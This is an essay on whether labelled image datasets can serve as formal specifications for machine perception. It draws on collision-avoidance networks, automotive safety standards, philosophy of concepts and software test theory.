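# Labelled Datasets as Specifications for Machine Perception

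## What a specification is and why vision systems usually lack one

A labelled dataset is a collection of inputs, here mostly images, each stored with the output that somebody has recorded as correct. This output is called the reference label, or often "ground truth" among engineers. Labelled datasets are the main resource for developing machine perception, the part of computing that turns sensor readings into facts about the surroundings, such as whether a person is crossing ahead of a car, where a runway is, or whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. Developers train a neural network on some of the labelled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels, and then count its errors on others.

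Nobody following this procedure writes down what the software must output for every image it might receive, as the standards of older engineering would require. The dataset takes the place of that statement. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) repeats the slogan "data is the new specification". Whether the slogan is true depends on the meaning of "specification", which is fairly exact.

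### Sorting a list

A mathematical function assigns exactly one output to every input in its domain. Some functions have an analytic form, an explicit formula or procedure that gives the output for every input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* uses the example of squaring, written as o = i², and points out that this one line stands for an infinite set of correct input-output pairs.

A specification is a statement of required behaviour that covers all inputs in a stated domain. It need not contain a recipe for the answer. Take a program that receives a list of numbers and must return them sorted. Two conditions settle whether it has done so:

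- no number in the output is larger than the one after it;
- the output holds the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

A sorting program's output must be in order and must contain exactly the same items as its input. Without the first condition, a program that returns the list unchanged would pass, and without the second, so would one that always returns 1, 2, 3. Together, the conditions determine exactly one correct output for every list, including lists nobody has thought of yet. They apply to all of the dozens of sorting methods programmers have invented.

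Specifications also make testing easier. A test oracle is whatever decides whether a system's output on a test input is right, and for sorting, a few lines of code are enough. Oracles often give verdicts on only some inputs, which the formal definition in Barr and colleagues allows. They also describe an ideal "ground truth" oracle, which covers every input and is always right, but which they say nobody can know except in trivial cases. The "ground truth" of a dataset is much more limited, since it is a finite set of recorded answers. Where no specification exists and no program can check the outputs, the last resort is a person who judges each one.

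### A network with a table to answer to

A neural network can have a specification even if its workings are hard to read, because the specification comes from outside the network. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two toy examples. One small network computes the larger of two numbers exactly, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. Another has the same layout but different weights, and it is much less clear what it computes. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049, (4, 9) into 9.026 and (4, 93) into 92.79. Given the specification that this network should also return the larger number, a reader can tell that the outputs are too high by 0.049, too high by 0.026 and too low by 0.21, even though the weights are still opaque.

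The ACAS X family of aircraft collision avoidance systems is a large-scale example. These systems advise pilots how to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. For each combination of positions and speeds on a grid, a computer calculates in advance a score for every possible advisory, and the system selects the advisory with the highest score. Even in reduced form, the table of scores needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB. Researchers therefore train neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

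Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for two simplified open-source versions of the system. The horizontal version uses 40 small networks with 53,792 grid inputs each, and the vertical version uses nine networks with 4,053,465 each. The group ran the networks on all of these inputs, about 38.6 million in total. Wherever a network's advisory differed from the table's, they added the table's entry to a small list of corrections, which the software checks before running the network. The networks alone agreed with the table on 99.65% of inputs in the horizontal version and 97.77% in the vertical one. With the corrections, agreement is 100% by construction, and the horizontal version takes up 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 222.83 MiB.

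The group also trained and tested the network on the same data. This was appropriate because the table is the specification and lists every input in the domain, so the network only has to memorise it. In most of machine learning, testing on the training data is a basic mistake, because a network can memorise its examples and fail on all other inputs.

The guarantee holds only at the grid points, and the software rounds any real encounter to the nearest one. The horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. The group estimates that a grid for the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each of the present networks.

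Agreement with the table also doesn't guarantee that aircraft stay apart, since the table might be a poor solution to that problem. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, borrows a distinction between a requirement, which describes a need in the world, and a specification, which describes the behaviour of a machine. Somebody has to show that the specification faithfully captures the requirement. She retells a forty-year-old example in which a computer controlling a chemical reactor was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were after a fault. The plant's engineers took "controlled variables" to include temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought it meant values in the software, such as the setting of the catalyst valve. A fault came just after the computer had opened that valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. Checking the program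 against the rule as its programmers read it would have found no error.

### A network without one

A table of all inputs would be impossibly large for a network that reports pedestrians seen by a camera behind a windscreen. A colour image of only 100 by 100 pixels consists of 30,000 numbers, each between 0 and 255, so the number of different images of that size has more than 72,000 digits. Filling in the table is an even greater difficulty than its size. A calculation filled the cells of the collision-avoidance table, but no such calculation exists for images, and the only known way to fill a cell is to show the image to a person.

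In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) describe this situation in mathematical notation. The target function f* (written f in the paper) is the ideal mapping from sensor input to correct output. It maps an image, a point in ℝⁿ, to one of a finite set C of classes, and it models human perception, so the correct class is the one a human would assign. The trained network is a second function, f̂, which approximates f* using only M labelled examples (x¹, c¹), …, (xᴹ, cᴹ). Since M points are very few in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, the approximation is hard to get right. They remark that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense", because the ideal is to match the labels that people assign.

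The symbol f* refers to human perception but provides no rule for working out how a person would classify a new image. The usual measure of a classifier's quality has the same gap because it is defined in terms of f*. This measure is the risk, the probability that f̂(x) differs from f*(x) when x is drawn at random from the images the system will encounter. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) takes the ultimate safety requirement to be f̂(x) = f*(x) for every x, but gives it up as impractical because there are too many images and asking people is too expensive. It uses a finite set of labelled images instead. A new image passes if it lies close enough to one of these and the network puts both in the same class.

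*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification for a network N as a pair of conditions, Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. N satisfies the specification if Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x for which Φ(x) holds. For the pedestrian detector, Ψ is simply the condition that the output is "pedestrian". Φ is much harder to write, because it would have to be a condition on pixel values that is true of all images showing a pedestrian and false of all others, and such a condition would itself be a pedestrian detector. Researchers mostly replace Φ with a small neighbourhood around one given photograph, within which the network's answer must not change. This property is called local robustness, and formal verification of learned models has largely concentrated on it, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025).

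Vision engineers use machine learning because they lack a specification. In lecture slides for a Caltech course, Abu-Mostafa says the essence of machine learning is that a pattern exists, that "we cannot pin down" the pattern mathematically, and that we have data on it. Bollig observes that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need the network, and *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues the same about direct access to an oracle. This reasoning holds for camera images but not for the collision-avoidance networks, whose developers had the complete function and trained an approximation to save memory.

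*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) questions how one would even specify a module that tells humans from other objects, and proposes specifying the whole vehicle instead: it must keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. This specification is precise and doesn't mention pixels, but checking it requires knowing where the objects are. A simulator has this information because it placed the objects. On a road, the vehicle has to find them through its sensors, so checking the property depends on perception, as Seshia and colleagues acknowledge by including a set of sensors in it. The proposal is a good one for judging vehicles, but it doesn't give the people who build the detector a way to tell whether its answer on a particular frame was right. For them, the paper recommends a "likely specification", inferred from observed behaviour, as good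 enough for testing.

### The V-model and the step that fails

Engineers of safety-critical systems commonly picture development as a V. Down the left arm, they break requirements for the whole system into requirements for subsystems, then components, then pieces of code. Up the right arm, they test the pieces, join them and test again, checking the results at each level against the requirements at the same level on the left. This lets an assessor trace any line of code to the hazard it helps prevent, and lets a carmaker buying a component know what the supplier promised.

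For a pedestrian detector, the hazard is that the car hits someone on foot. The car must therefore brake for a person in its path, so the camera software must report people within, say, fifty metres. Ordinary language is adequate for these requirements, and *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of a leading safety standard for road vehicles, accepts that abstract requirements like these can be complete and can be traced to hazards. At the next level down, the V-model calls for a specification of the software's detailed behaviour, which means stating which arrays of pixels count as a person. This specification is missing from the left arm of the V, so the matching step on the right arm has no requirement to verify the component against. Engineers can still test the assembled car, for instance with a dummy on a track, but each test covers only one situation.

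Training does not fix this problem. The same study points out that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so its success on those examples cannot count as verification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which addresses the same standard, says a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases.

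The collision-avoidance work suggests that the lack of a specification is a bigger problem than the probabilistic nature of machine learning. Shaw reports an argument by the safety engineer Philip Koopman that machine learning breaks the V-model because it is probabilistic and the V-model requires rigour. This is partly right, but the collision-avoidance networks were also trained statistically and made mistakes. Their makers could still find and correct every mistake on the grid because they had something to compare the outputs with.

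### Teaching and judging

Without a written requirement, developers use the dataset both to train the system and to judge it. Seca (2021) writes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that the data is considered the oracle in machine learning. Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. The learning algorithm uses the training set to fit the network's weights. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the network and pick settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers. They hold back the test set for a final measurement. Seca explains that the validation and test sets have to be separate because the more settings developers try, the more likely it is that one of them will fit the validation set perfectly. This is why developers are advised to keep some unseen data for one last test.

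Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), who all work for the car-parts maker DENSO, try to fit the two jobs back into the V-model in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*. They treat the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as part of the design specification, so the customer and the developer should agree on the test data before any training begins. Their example prescribes a mix of conditions (40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days, 10% rainy nights) and a required performance for each. On fine days the network should recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, and on fine nights 85% of both. A supplier could sign a requirement like this, but it leaves open which images show a pedestrian, and the supplier has to rely on the labels for that.

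Developers usually gather one pool of data and split it, so the training and test images come from the same source. Kuwajima and colleagues object that the two parts then closely resemble each other, but that their relation to the conditions of actual use is unknown. The labels raise a similar worry because the same annotators, following the same rules, often label both parts. If the annotators of a street dataset never marked people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, the network would learn from the training labels to ignore them, and ignoring them in the test wouldn't lower its score.

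## Can a category such as "pedestrian" be defined in rules?

A written definition of "pedestrian" would tell annotators what to do about people in wheelchairs, and it would give testers something to check the labels against. Since about 2012, several engineers who study car safety have argued that nobody can write an adequate one. Their argument has three premises:

1. A specification of a perception system must be checkable on raw sensor input, which for a camera means an array of pixel values.
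2. Human categories such as "pedestrian" have no conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, meaning conditions that every member meets and every non-member fails.
3. Defining the category by its visible parts, such as legs, a torso and a head, only moves the problem to the parts.

Philosophers and psychologists have argued about human categories for decades, but the main difficulty in defining "pedestrian" with rules is that the rules must work on pixels.

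### Airbags and object recognition

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, who worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts maker Bosch, made an early version of the argument in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012). They wrote that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control rely on physical models of the car's motion that are complete enough for engineers to derive a full specification and show that the design is safe. A system that brakes for other road users also has to interpret its surroundings and predict what people will do next. Its models rely on assumptions that are false in some situations, but without those assumptions the system would never act in time.

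Physical models can fail too. An airbag's designers translate "accident" into a certain acceleration in a certain direction. Spanfelner and colleagues cite a court case in which a pothole produced the same acceleration and set off the airbag, which led to an accident. The airbag's specification was still complete, because it fixed for every acceleration whether the airbag should fire. Engineers can also predict that such a device might fail in the narrow band of accelerations that could come from either a collision or something harmless.

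Nobody can describe all existing objects and their classes, so developers of object recognition systems generalise from classified samples. Spanfelner and colleagues hold that nobody can judge in advance, even in theory, what effect this will have on images outside the sample. They illustrate the danger with a straight line fitted to points from a sine curve. The line passes close enough to the sampled points, but no choice of slope and height would make it follow the curve.

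In this version, the difficulty is that there are too many objects to describe. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, which builds on it, suggests a deeper reason. Some perceptual functions may be "inherently unspecifiable", because a car moves in a human world and must recognise human categories, which rules capture only in part. Its only cited evidence for this is a review of psychology experiments by Rouder and Ratcliff (2006), *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization*. They asked whether people sort things by abstract rules or by comparison with remembered examples, and found that people do both, relying on rules when the items were easy to confuse and on remembered examples when the items were distinct.

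This is evidence about how people sort things into categories, and a category can have an exact definition that people don't use. Most people, for example, recognise a square without measuring its sides and angles. Trying to write a definition of "pedestrian" is a more direct way to find out whether it has one.

### Two rules for recognising a pedestrian

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, by Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki, describes two kinds of rule for defining a category. It treats the detector as a function F that takes an image I and returns yes or no. A condition C is sufficient if C(I) implies F(I) = yes, meaning everything that meets the condition belongs to the class. It is necessary if F(I) = yes implies C(I), meaning everything in the class meets the condition. A classical definition is a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

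The proposed sufficient condition is that an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, appropriately connected and in a standing posture, is a pedestrian. The proposed necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts how Socrates tested definitions of piety and courage by looking for counterexamples. These conditions can be tested the same way, by looking for counterexamples on streets.

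| Case | Body plan | Height limit | Is it a pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person using a wheelchair | Not met (seated) | Met | Yes |
| Person half hidden by a parked car | Not met (legs out of view) | Met | Yes |
| Mannequin in a shop window | Met | Met | No |
| Reflection of a person in a shop window | Met | Met | Not where the figure appears |

The wheelchair user and the half-hidden person don't refute either rule, because a sufficient condition may miss some members of the class. But neither rule classifies objects that lack the body plan and are under 8 feet tall, which include dogs and dustbins as well as people in wheelchairs. Rules with such gaps can still partially check a detector, but they don't define its task.

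The mannequin is a true counterexample, since it meets a condition that is supposed to guarantee a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki allow for such cases by claiming only that both rules are highly likely to hold. They also mention a possible constraint from context, that a pedestrian cannot be in a store window. This would exclude a mannequin on display, but not one being carried across the street. It would also exclude the reflection, which looks like a figure standing behind the glass. If the person reflected is out of the camera's direct view and about to step into the road, the constraint would discard the only sign of them.

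The height limit has exceptions as well. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* puts it at 9 feet instead of 8, which would include Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. A street performer on stilts can exceed both limits. A program also can't check the limit from a single image alone. An object twice as tall and twice as far away fills the same pixels, so the program needs to know the distance, which has to come from a laser scanner, a second camera or an assumption such as flat ground.

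### Families, prototypes and definitions

Someone could repair the body plan by adding alternatives, such as being seated in a wheelchair, missing an arm, or being hidden below the waist by a car. Wittgenstein considered a similar move in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he asked what board games, card games, ball games and the Olympic games have in common. Some have winners and losers, but patience and a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall do not, and games vary widely in how much they depend on skill and luck. He found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities like those between relatives, which he called "family resemblances". He answered that anyone who said games have something in common because each fits at least one alternative on a list was only playing with words.

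An engineer could accept a long, ugly list of alternatives as a specification if it were complete. But nobody has drawn a boundary around the concept, so nobody can tell when the list is finished. Wittgenstein adds that we can draw one "for a special purpose", and road safety is surely such a purpose. A carmaker can decide that wheelchair users count as pedestrians and that mannequins do not. In Wittgenstein's view, the resulting category would be only akin to the one people had before, but few engineers would mind. Vague edges alone therefore don't make a category impossible to specify.

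Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They took six broad categories, including furniture, vehicle and fruit, with 20 items in each, and asked 400 psychology students to list the attributes of some of the items, with 90 seconds for each. In four categories, just one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Three of the four shared attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, also applied to many things outside the category.

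Some items were much better examples of their category than others, and these shared the most attributes with the rest. The rank correlations between typicality and shared attributes ranged from 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical, which included skates and an elevator, had two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel certain a definition exists because they think of the best examples, which have a lot in common. The wheelchair ranked twelfth of the 20 vehicles on the list.

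The results support the premise less strongly for the objects a car has to detect. In a later experiment with photographs, Rosch and Mervis found that narrower categories such as car, truck and chair had many more attributes common to all their members, and "person" is probably closer to these than to "furniture". Lists of attributes also cannot prove that no definition exists, and Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent one.

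A stronger defence of definitions is that a prototype is only part of a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) traces this proposal to Osherson and Smith (1981) and Landau (1982). On this view, people use the prototype for quick recognition, but for considered judgements they use the concept's core, which is a definition. Experiments show the difference between the two kinds of judgement. When asked about a dog that surgery has made to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. *Family resemblances and criteria*, an article in *Synthese*, objects in a similar spirit to the usual reading of Wittgenstein, on the grounds that relatives may look alike because they belong to one family, but looking alike does not make them a family.

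The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects definitional cores because they bring back the problems of definitions in general, which have a poor record. Philosophers have been trying to repair the definition of "knowledge" since 1963 without reaching agreement. For "pedestrian", though, a usable core is easy to state: a living human being on or near a road who is on foot or in a wheelchair. This core gives the right answer for all four cases in the table, but it relies on facts that the pixels may not contain. A camera records the light coming off surfaces, and a good wax figure reflects light much as a person does. Concepts may therefore have definitional cores that do not help anyone specify a detector.

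### The grounding problem

A rule for images has to refer to things that appear in images, which is why the body plan lists visible parts. Salay and Czarnecki write it in formal logic. An object in image I meets the condition if I contains parts l, l′, t, a, a′ and h such that:

Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

The notation makes mistakes easy to find. The formula doesn't require the head to be attached to anything, and it no longer requires a standing posture. Correcting these mistakes would not make the rule easier to apply, because a program that receives 30,000 numbers has no way of telling which of them form a leg. Legs can be covered by jeans, skirts or plaster casts, and like "pedestrian", "leg" has no definition in pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. Dividing the leg into thigh, knee and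 shin would not solve it, because those words would also need definitions.

Empiricist philosophers attempted a similar task. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), they claimed that sensory conditions define our concepts, so that "material object", for instance, is defined by certain possibilities of sensation. This claim belongs to the classical view of concepts, which has produced few successful definitions, according to the encyclopedia.

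People do not need such definitions because they can stop explaining once the listener understands. Wittgenstein makes the general point that an explanation needs a further explanation only where it would otherwise be misunderstood. Anyone who reads "two legs" can already recognise legs, so the body plan could help in instructions to human annotators even though a computer cannot use it.

Salay and Czarnecki respond to the grounding problem by proposing that engineers could specify a pedestrian with a jointed wire-frame figure of the body instead of words. A program can try to fit this figure to an image. Developers have detected pedestrians successfully with a method of this kind, the Deformable Part Model. But they train it partly on examples, as Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge, so the parts still depend on labelled images. The advantage is that an engineer can look at the figure and see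 which arrangements of parts it allows.

Much of the argument depends on this demand that people be able to inspect a specification. In one sense, a formula for recognising pedestrians already exists, because a trained network is a long piece of arithmetic that gives an output for every image. Besides coverage, Salay and Czarnecki ask that a specification have a formally defined meaning, allow automated reasoning, and let a person who examines it understand its limits, and so be confident about what falls inside them. A network has an exact meaning, but nobody can tell from its weights which images it will accept. The argument therefore gives good reasons to think that nobody can write an analytic form of f* that people could compare with what they mean by "pedestrian", as an assessor needs to do, but it does not prove that no analytic form exists.

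### Runways, obstacles and rendered scenes

Some perceptual tasks have answers that don't depend on a human category. One is estimating an aircraft's position from an image of a runway. In the simplest model of a camera, a point X metres to the side of the lens, Y metres above or below it and Z metres ahead of it appears in the image at

u = kX / Z, v = kY / Z,

where u and v are distances in pixels from the centre of the image and k is the focal length, also in pixels. Suppose that k is 2,000 and that the near end of a runway known to be 45 metres wide takes up 60 pixels. The camera is then 2,000 × 45 / 60 = 1,500 metres from that end. With surveyed coordinates for all four corners, the same equations generally determine the camera's full position and orientation. Engineers can calculate the effect of errors as well. If the software measured 62 pixels, the answer would come out at about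 1,452 metres.

The calculation starts from the runway's corners, which a program still has to find in the image despite rain, glare and worn paint. As with pedestrian detection, no equation covers this step. But here engineers can check the result without looking at the image, because a satellite receiver can record where the aircraft was, and the camera equation then gives the pixels where the corners must lie. There is also little doubt about what counts as a runway, because aviation authorities publish lists of them.

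For some purposes, a car can also do without the category "pedestrian". Since all pedestrians are obstacles, a car that avoids every obstacle will avoid every pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki hold that "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete specification but that "detect obstacles within 10 meters" does, and that a conventional program can meet it using laser and radar sensors. They propose that engineers program any requirement they can specify completely instead of using machine learning. The category still matters when a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, or when it has to predict movement, because a person, unlike a dustbin, may change direction at any moment.

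The word "obstacle" also needs a definition. Spanfelner and colleagues begin with the safety goal of preventing unintended emergency braking and refine it into a rule that the brake must stay off if no obstacle is detected. Engineers then have to define an obstacle, perhaps as an object with a certain trajectory, and after that define an object. A plastic bag blowing across the road also reflects a laser beam. Engineers can instead use physical quantities, for instance by counting anything above a given size in the car's path as an obstacle. This simpler requirement is a real exception to the argument, but the car will sometimes brake hard for a bag, which endangers whoever is driving behind. To make the car ignore bags, engineers would have to bring categories back in.

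In computer graphics, a renderer computes an image from a description of a scene, using the camera equation and rules for light and materials. The description records which objects are people, so every image comes with a correct label. A detector has to work from the image back to the scene, and the camera equation doesn't determine which scene produced an image. Doubling a point's scene coordinates X, Y and Z leaves its image coordinates u and v unchanged. A person, a statue twice the size at twice the distance and a life-sized photograph on the side of a van can all produce the same pixels. A renderer can therefore generate any number of correctly labelled images without providing a rule for labelling images from a real camera. Somebody also has to decide which of its digital figures count as pedestrians.

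The argument applies in full to a perceptual task if nobody knows a rule that leads from the sensor readings to the answer and if the right answer depends on what people would call the thing. Seshia and colleagues have such tasks in mind when they call formal specification "perhaps even impossible if the task involves a version of the Turing test", in which a machine has to answer as a person would. Examples include detecting pedestrians and interpreting a police officer's hand signals. Finding tumours on scans meets only the first condition, because no known formula leads from the pixels to the tissue, but a tissue sample can show whether a tumour is present, whatever anyone thinks of the image. Measuring distances and detecting solid objects by laser mostly fall outside the argument. Many systems combine both sorts of task. A landing aid, for example, may find the corners of a runway with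 a trained network and then calculate the aircraft's position with the camera equation. Its makers can write a specification for the calculation, but they still depend on labelled examples for the network.

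## Can a finite set of examples serve as a specification?

Some engineers who work on certifying software for aircraft and trains accept this dependence on examples and argue that if people can define a task only this way, the examples should count as its specification. Critics reply that a specification has to cover inputs nobody has listed, and that no list can do this. Both sides agree about how training works but disagree about how much a finite set of examples determines about inputs outside it. Philosophers, software testers and learning theorists have all worked on this question.

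### Datasets as requirements

Aviation software has high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and low-level requirements, which describe how programmers should implement it, often with formulas. Banks and Ashmore (2019), in *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, call a network's training data "an abstract form" of the low-level requirements, because the data, together with the learning algorithm and the network's structure, determine how the network behaves.

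Their fictional example is an unmanned aircraft that must detect when it has landed on rough ground. The high-level requirement is to classify the aircraft as in the air, on approach, landing or landed, using its height, its airspeed and two accelerations. Labelled recordings of flights, rather than a written document, define which readings count as "landing".

If the data are requirements, engineers can check them like any other requirements. Banks and Ashmore derive nine properties to establish about the data, including that they are unbiased, sufficient and consistent with one another. Consistency can be hard to achieve when different situations produce similar inputs. For example, an aircraft's sensors can give much the same readings during a very smooth landing on a wet runway as in flight, so similar inputs end up with different labels. The engineers may then have to add a sensor, because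 the existing readings cannot separate the two cases.

*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar proposal for a camera system that reads railway signals. It describes the dataset as, to some extent, an "explicit, or enumerated, version" of the high-level specification. The dataset must therefore meet the usual demands on a specification. Every input-output pair must be correct, the pairs must represent all foreseeable conditions, and the dataset must not specify any harmful extra behaviour. Since nobody can list every image, the paper replaces strict completeness with a statistical criterion. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), goes furthest, stating that in some cases data "may even be the only way to specify the intended function".

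Requiring the pairs to be correct is a problem for this strongest claim. Picard and colleagues want engineers to validate each pair against the specification before training, which is possible only if a specification exists apart from the dataset. Railways have one, because their rules define the signals. For pedestrians, engineers can usually check a label only against another person's opinion.

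*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* rejects training sets as a substitute for specifications. It reviews the verification and testing methods that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 recommends, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. It estimates that without a specification, about half of the methods in each group no longer apply, even if engineers can read the program's inner workings. Calling the dataset a specification would not make those methods applicable. For example, a tester can try values just above and just below a written speed limit, but a list of examples contains no stated limits.

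### Counting the functions that fit

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains 70,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a label from 0 to 9. The real images are in shades of grey, but suppose that every pixel is either black or white. There are then 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A function that sorts them into ten classes assigns one of ten digits to each image, so there are 10^(2^784) such functions. Fixing the labels of 70,000 different images leaves

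10^(2^784 − 70,000)

functions that agree with every label.

The labels rule out all but one in every 10^70,000 functions, but they don't narrow the choice for any unlisted image. Of the remaining functions, exactly a tenth classify a given unlisted image as a 0, a tenth as a 1, and so on, even if the image differs from a labelled 7 by a single pixel. Anyone can check a smaller case by hand. There are 16 black-and-white images of 2 by 2 pixels, and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to divide them into "yes" and "no". Labelling ten of the images leaves 2^6 = 64 functions. For each unlabelled image, 32 of these assign "yes". By contrast, the two conditions for sorting a list leave only one function for all lists.

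One objection is that nearly all of the 2^784 images are random speckle that nobody will ask a computer to read. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define a measure of how incompletely a dataset specifies a task, and they limit it to natural images for this reason. They say the measure would otherwise be pointless, because virtually every conceivable model would score badly.

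The restriction is sensible, but it still leaves the labels of unlisted images undetermined. If only a billion of the images looked like something a person might write, 10^999,930,000 functions would still agree with all 70,000 labels, and for any unlisted image, equal numbers of them would give each possible label. Preferring "7" for the image that differs by one pixel requires assuming that similar images usually belong to the same class. Every learning algorithm relies on such assumptions, which researchers call its inductive biases. The dataset doesn't contain them, so the examples alone are an incomplete specification.

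### Grue and quus

Philosophers found the same gap in ordinary reasoning. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second statement implies that emeralds first examined after that time will be blue.

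Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a definition needs to mention one depends on the vocabulary one starts with. If "bleen" means blue until that time and green afterwards, people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the time to define "green". In his view, we prefer "green" because it has a long record of use in predictions, not because of anything in the evidence about emeralds.

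Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents an arithmetical version of this problem. The "quus" function returns the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise returns 5. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all her past answers fit quus as well as plus. When she now says that 68 plus 57 is 125, a sceptic asks what shows that she meant plus all along and not quus, which would make the right answer 5. Her past answers can't show this, because they fit both functions. An explanation in words can't either, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words in the same way.

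Developers of a pedestrian detector face both Goodman's puzzle about evidence and Kripke's puzzle about meaning. The training algorithm has to return one of the many functions that fit the labels, and the labels don't show which one the developers had in mind. If no image contains a wheelchair user, the labels fit "person on foot" and "person on or near the road" equally well. An engineer can ask the carmaker which it wants. Kripke's sceptic would say the reply is just as open to reinterpretation, but it is usually good enough for a contract.

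Rival functions also don't have to be as contrived as grue. Teney and colleagues point out that photographs often show birds in natural surroundings and cars in cities. A network can then label most of these photographs correctly by recognising either the object or the background. "Contains a bird" and "shows natural scenery" are both ordinary concepts, but only the first applies to a photograph of a bird in a street.

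### When a test set identifies a program

A finite set of examples can sometimes determine a function. If the function is a straight line, for example, two points determine it. Around 1980, software testers built a theory on assumptions of this kind. Budd (1980) called the first chapter of his thesis "Testing as an inductive process". In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) looked for a finite set of inputs that would prove a program correct if it matched the intended function on all of them, as long as the program was not "pathological".

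Bergadano and Gunetti (1996), in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, set out two definitions that go back to Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin (1982). Let P be the program under test and P_c a correct program. A test set T is reliable if

P(x) = P_c(x) for every x in T implies P = P_c,

so that passing the tests proves P correct. This definition is of little practical use when nobody has P_c. The other definition replaces it with a known set of alternative programs that contains at least one correct program. T is adequate if, for every alternative that behaves differently from P, at least one test in T reveals the difference. If P gives the right answer on all of these tests, P must be correct.

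They also describe a way to build such a test set. A learning algorithm constructs an alternative program that fits the tests so far, and the computer searches for an input on which this program and P differ. It adds that input to the tests and repeats until no alternative program fits. In one of their examples, 16 alternative programs check whether an item is in a list. The search can be difficult even with few alternatives, because no general method can decide whether two programs compute the same function, so their software stops after a time limit.

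The link between testing and learning from data comes from Weyuker's *Assessing Test Data Adequacy through Program Inference* (1983), which proposes that a test set is adequate if a learning procedure given only the test inputs and outputs can reconstruct the program. Fraser and Walkinshaw, in *Behaviourally Adequate Software Testing*, show why this is attractive with a short program that sorts people by body mass index, in which the programmer has typed 21 instead of 25 as the upper limit for "normal". Five tests exercise every path through the code, and all pass because none has an index between 21 and 25. Yet the program would wrongly classify somebody 1.80 metres tall who weighs 75 kilograms, an index of about 23, as overweight. The five tests are inadequate by Weyuker's criterion because nobody could work out the limits from them.

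Under the criterion, a dataset of labelled images specifies f* if f* is the only candidate that fits it. Whether a finite dataset can do this depends on the candidates. Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, study restricted classes of programs in which a finite test set can distinguish any two functions. If the candidates are all possible functions on images, the dataset must label every possible image. Neural networks come close to this extreme. Kuwajima and colleagues note that deep networks easily fit even random labels, so fitting the training labels rules out very little.

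### A tolerance instead of an exact match

Learning theory offers a way forward that gives up exact identification. Writing in 1988, Angluin contrasted methods that must name the right concept exactly, in a single guess, with a probabilistic criterion that Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1984. Under Valiant's criterion, inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, and a learned function may be wrong on a small share of them. If P now stands for the distribution and ε for the largest tolerable error rate, the acceptable functions are

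{g : P(g(x) ≠ f*(x)) ≤ ε}.

This definition is a specification because every function either satisfies it or doesn't. More than one function can satisfy it, as with many specifications. But the definition contains no examples. The labelled images are a sample that developers use to find a function that satisfies the definition, and to check whether they have found one. Calling the data the specification therefore confuses the standard with the evidence that a function meets it.

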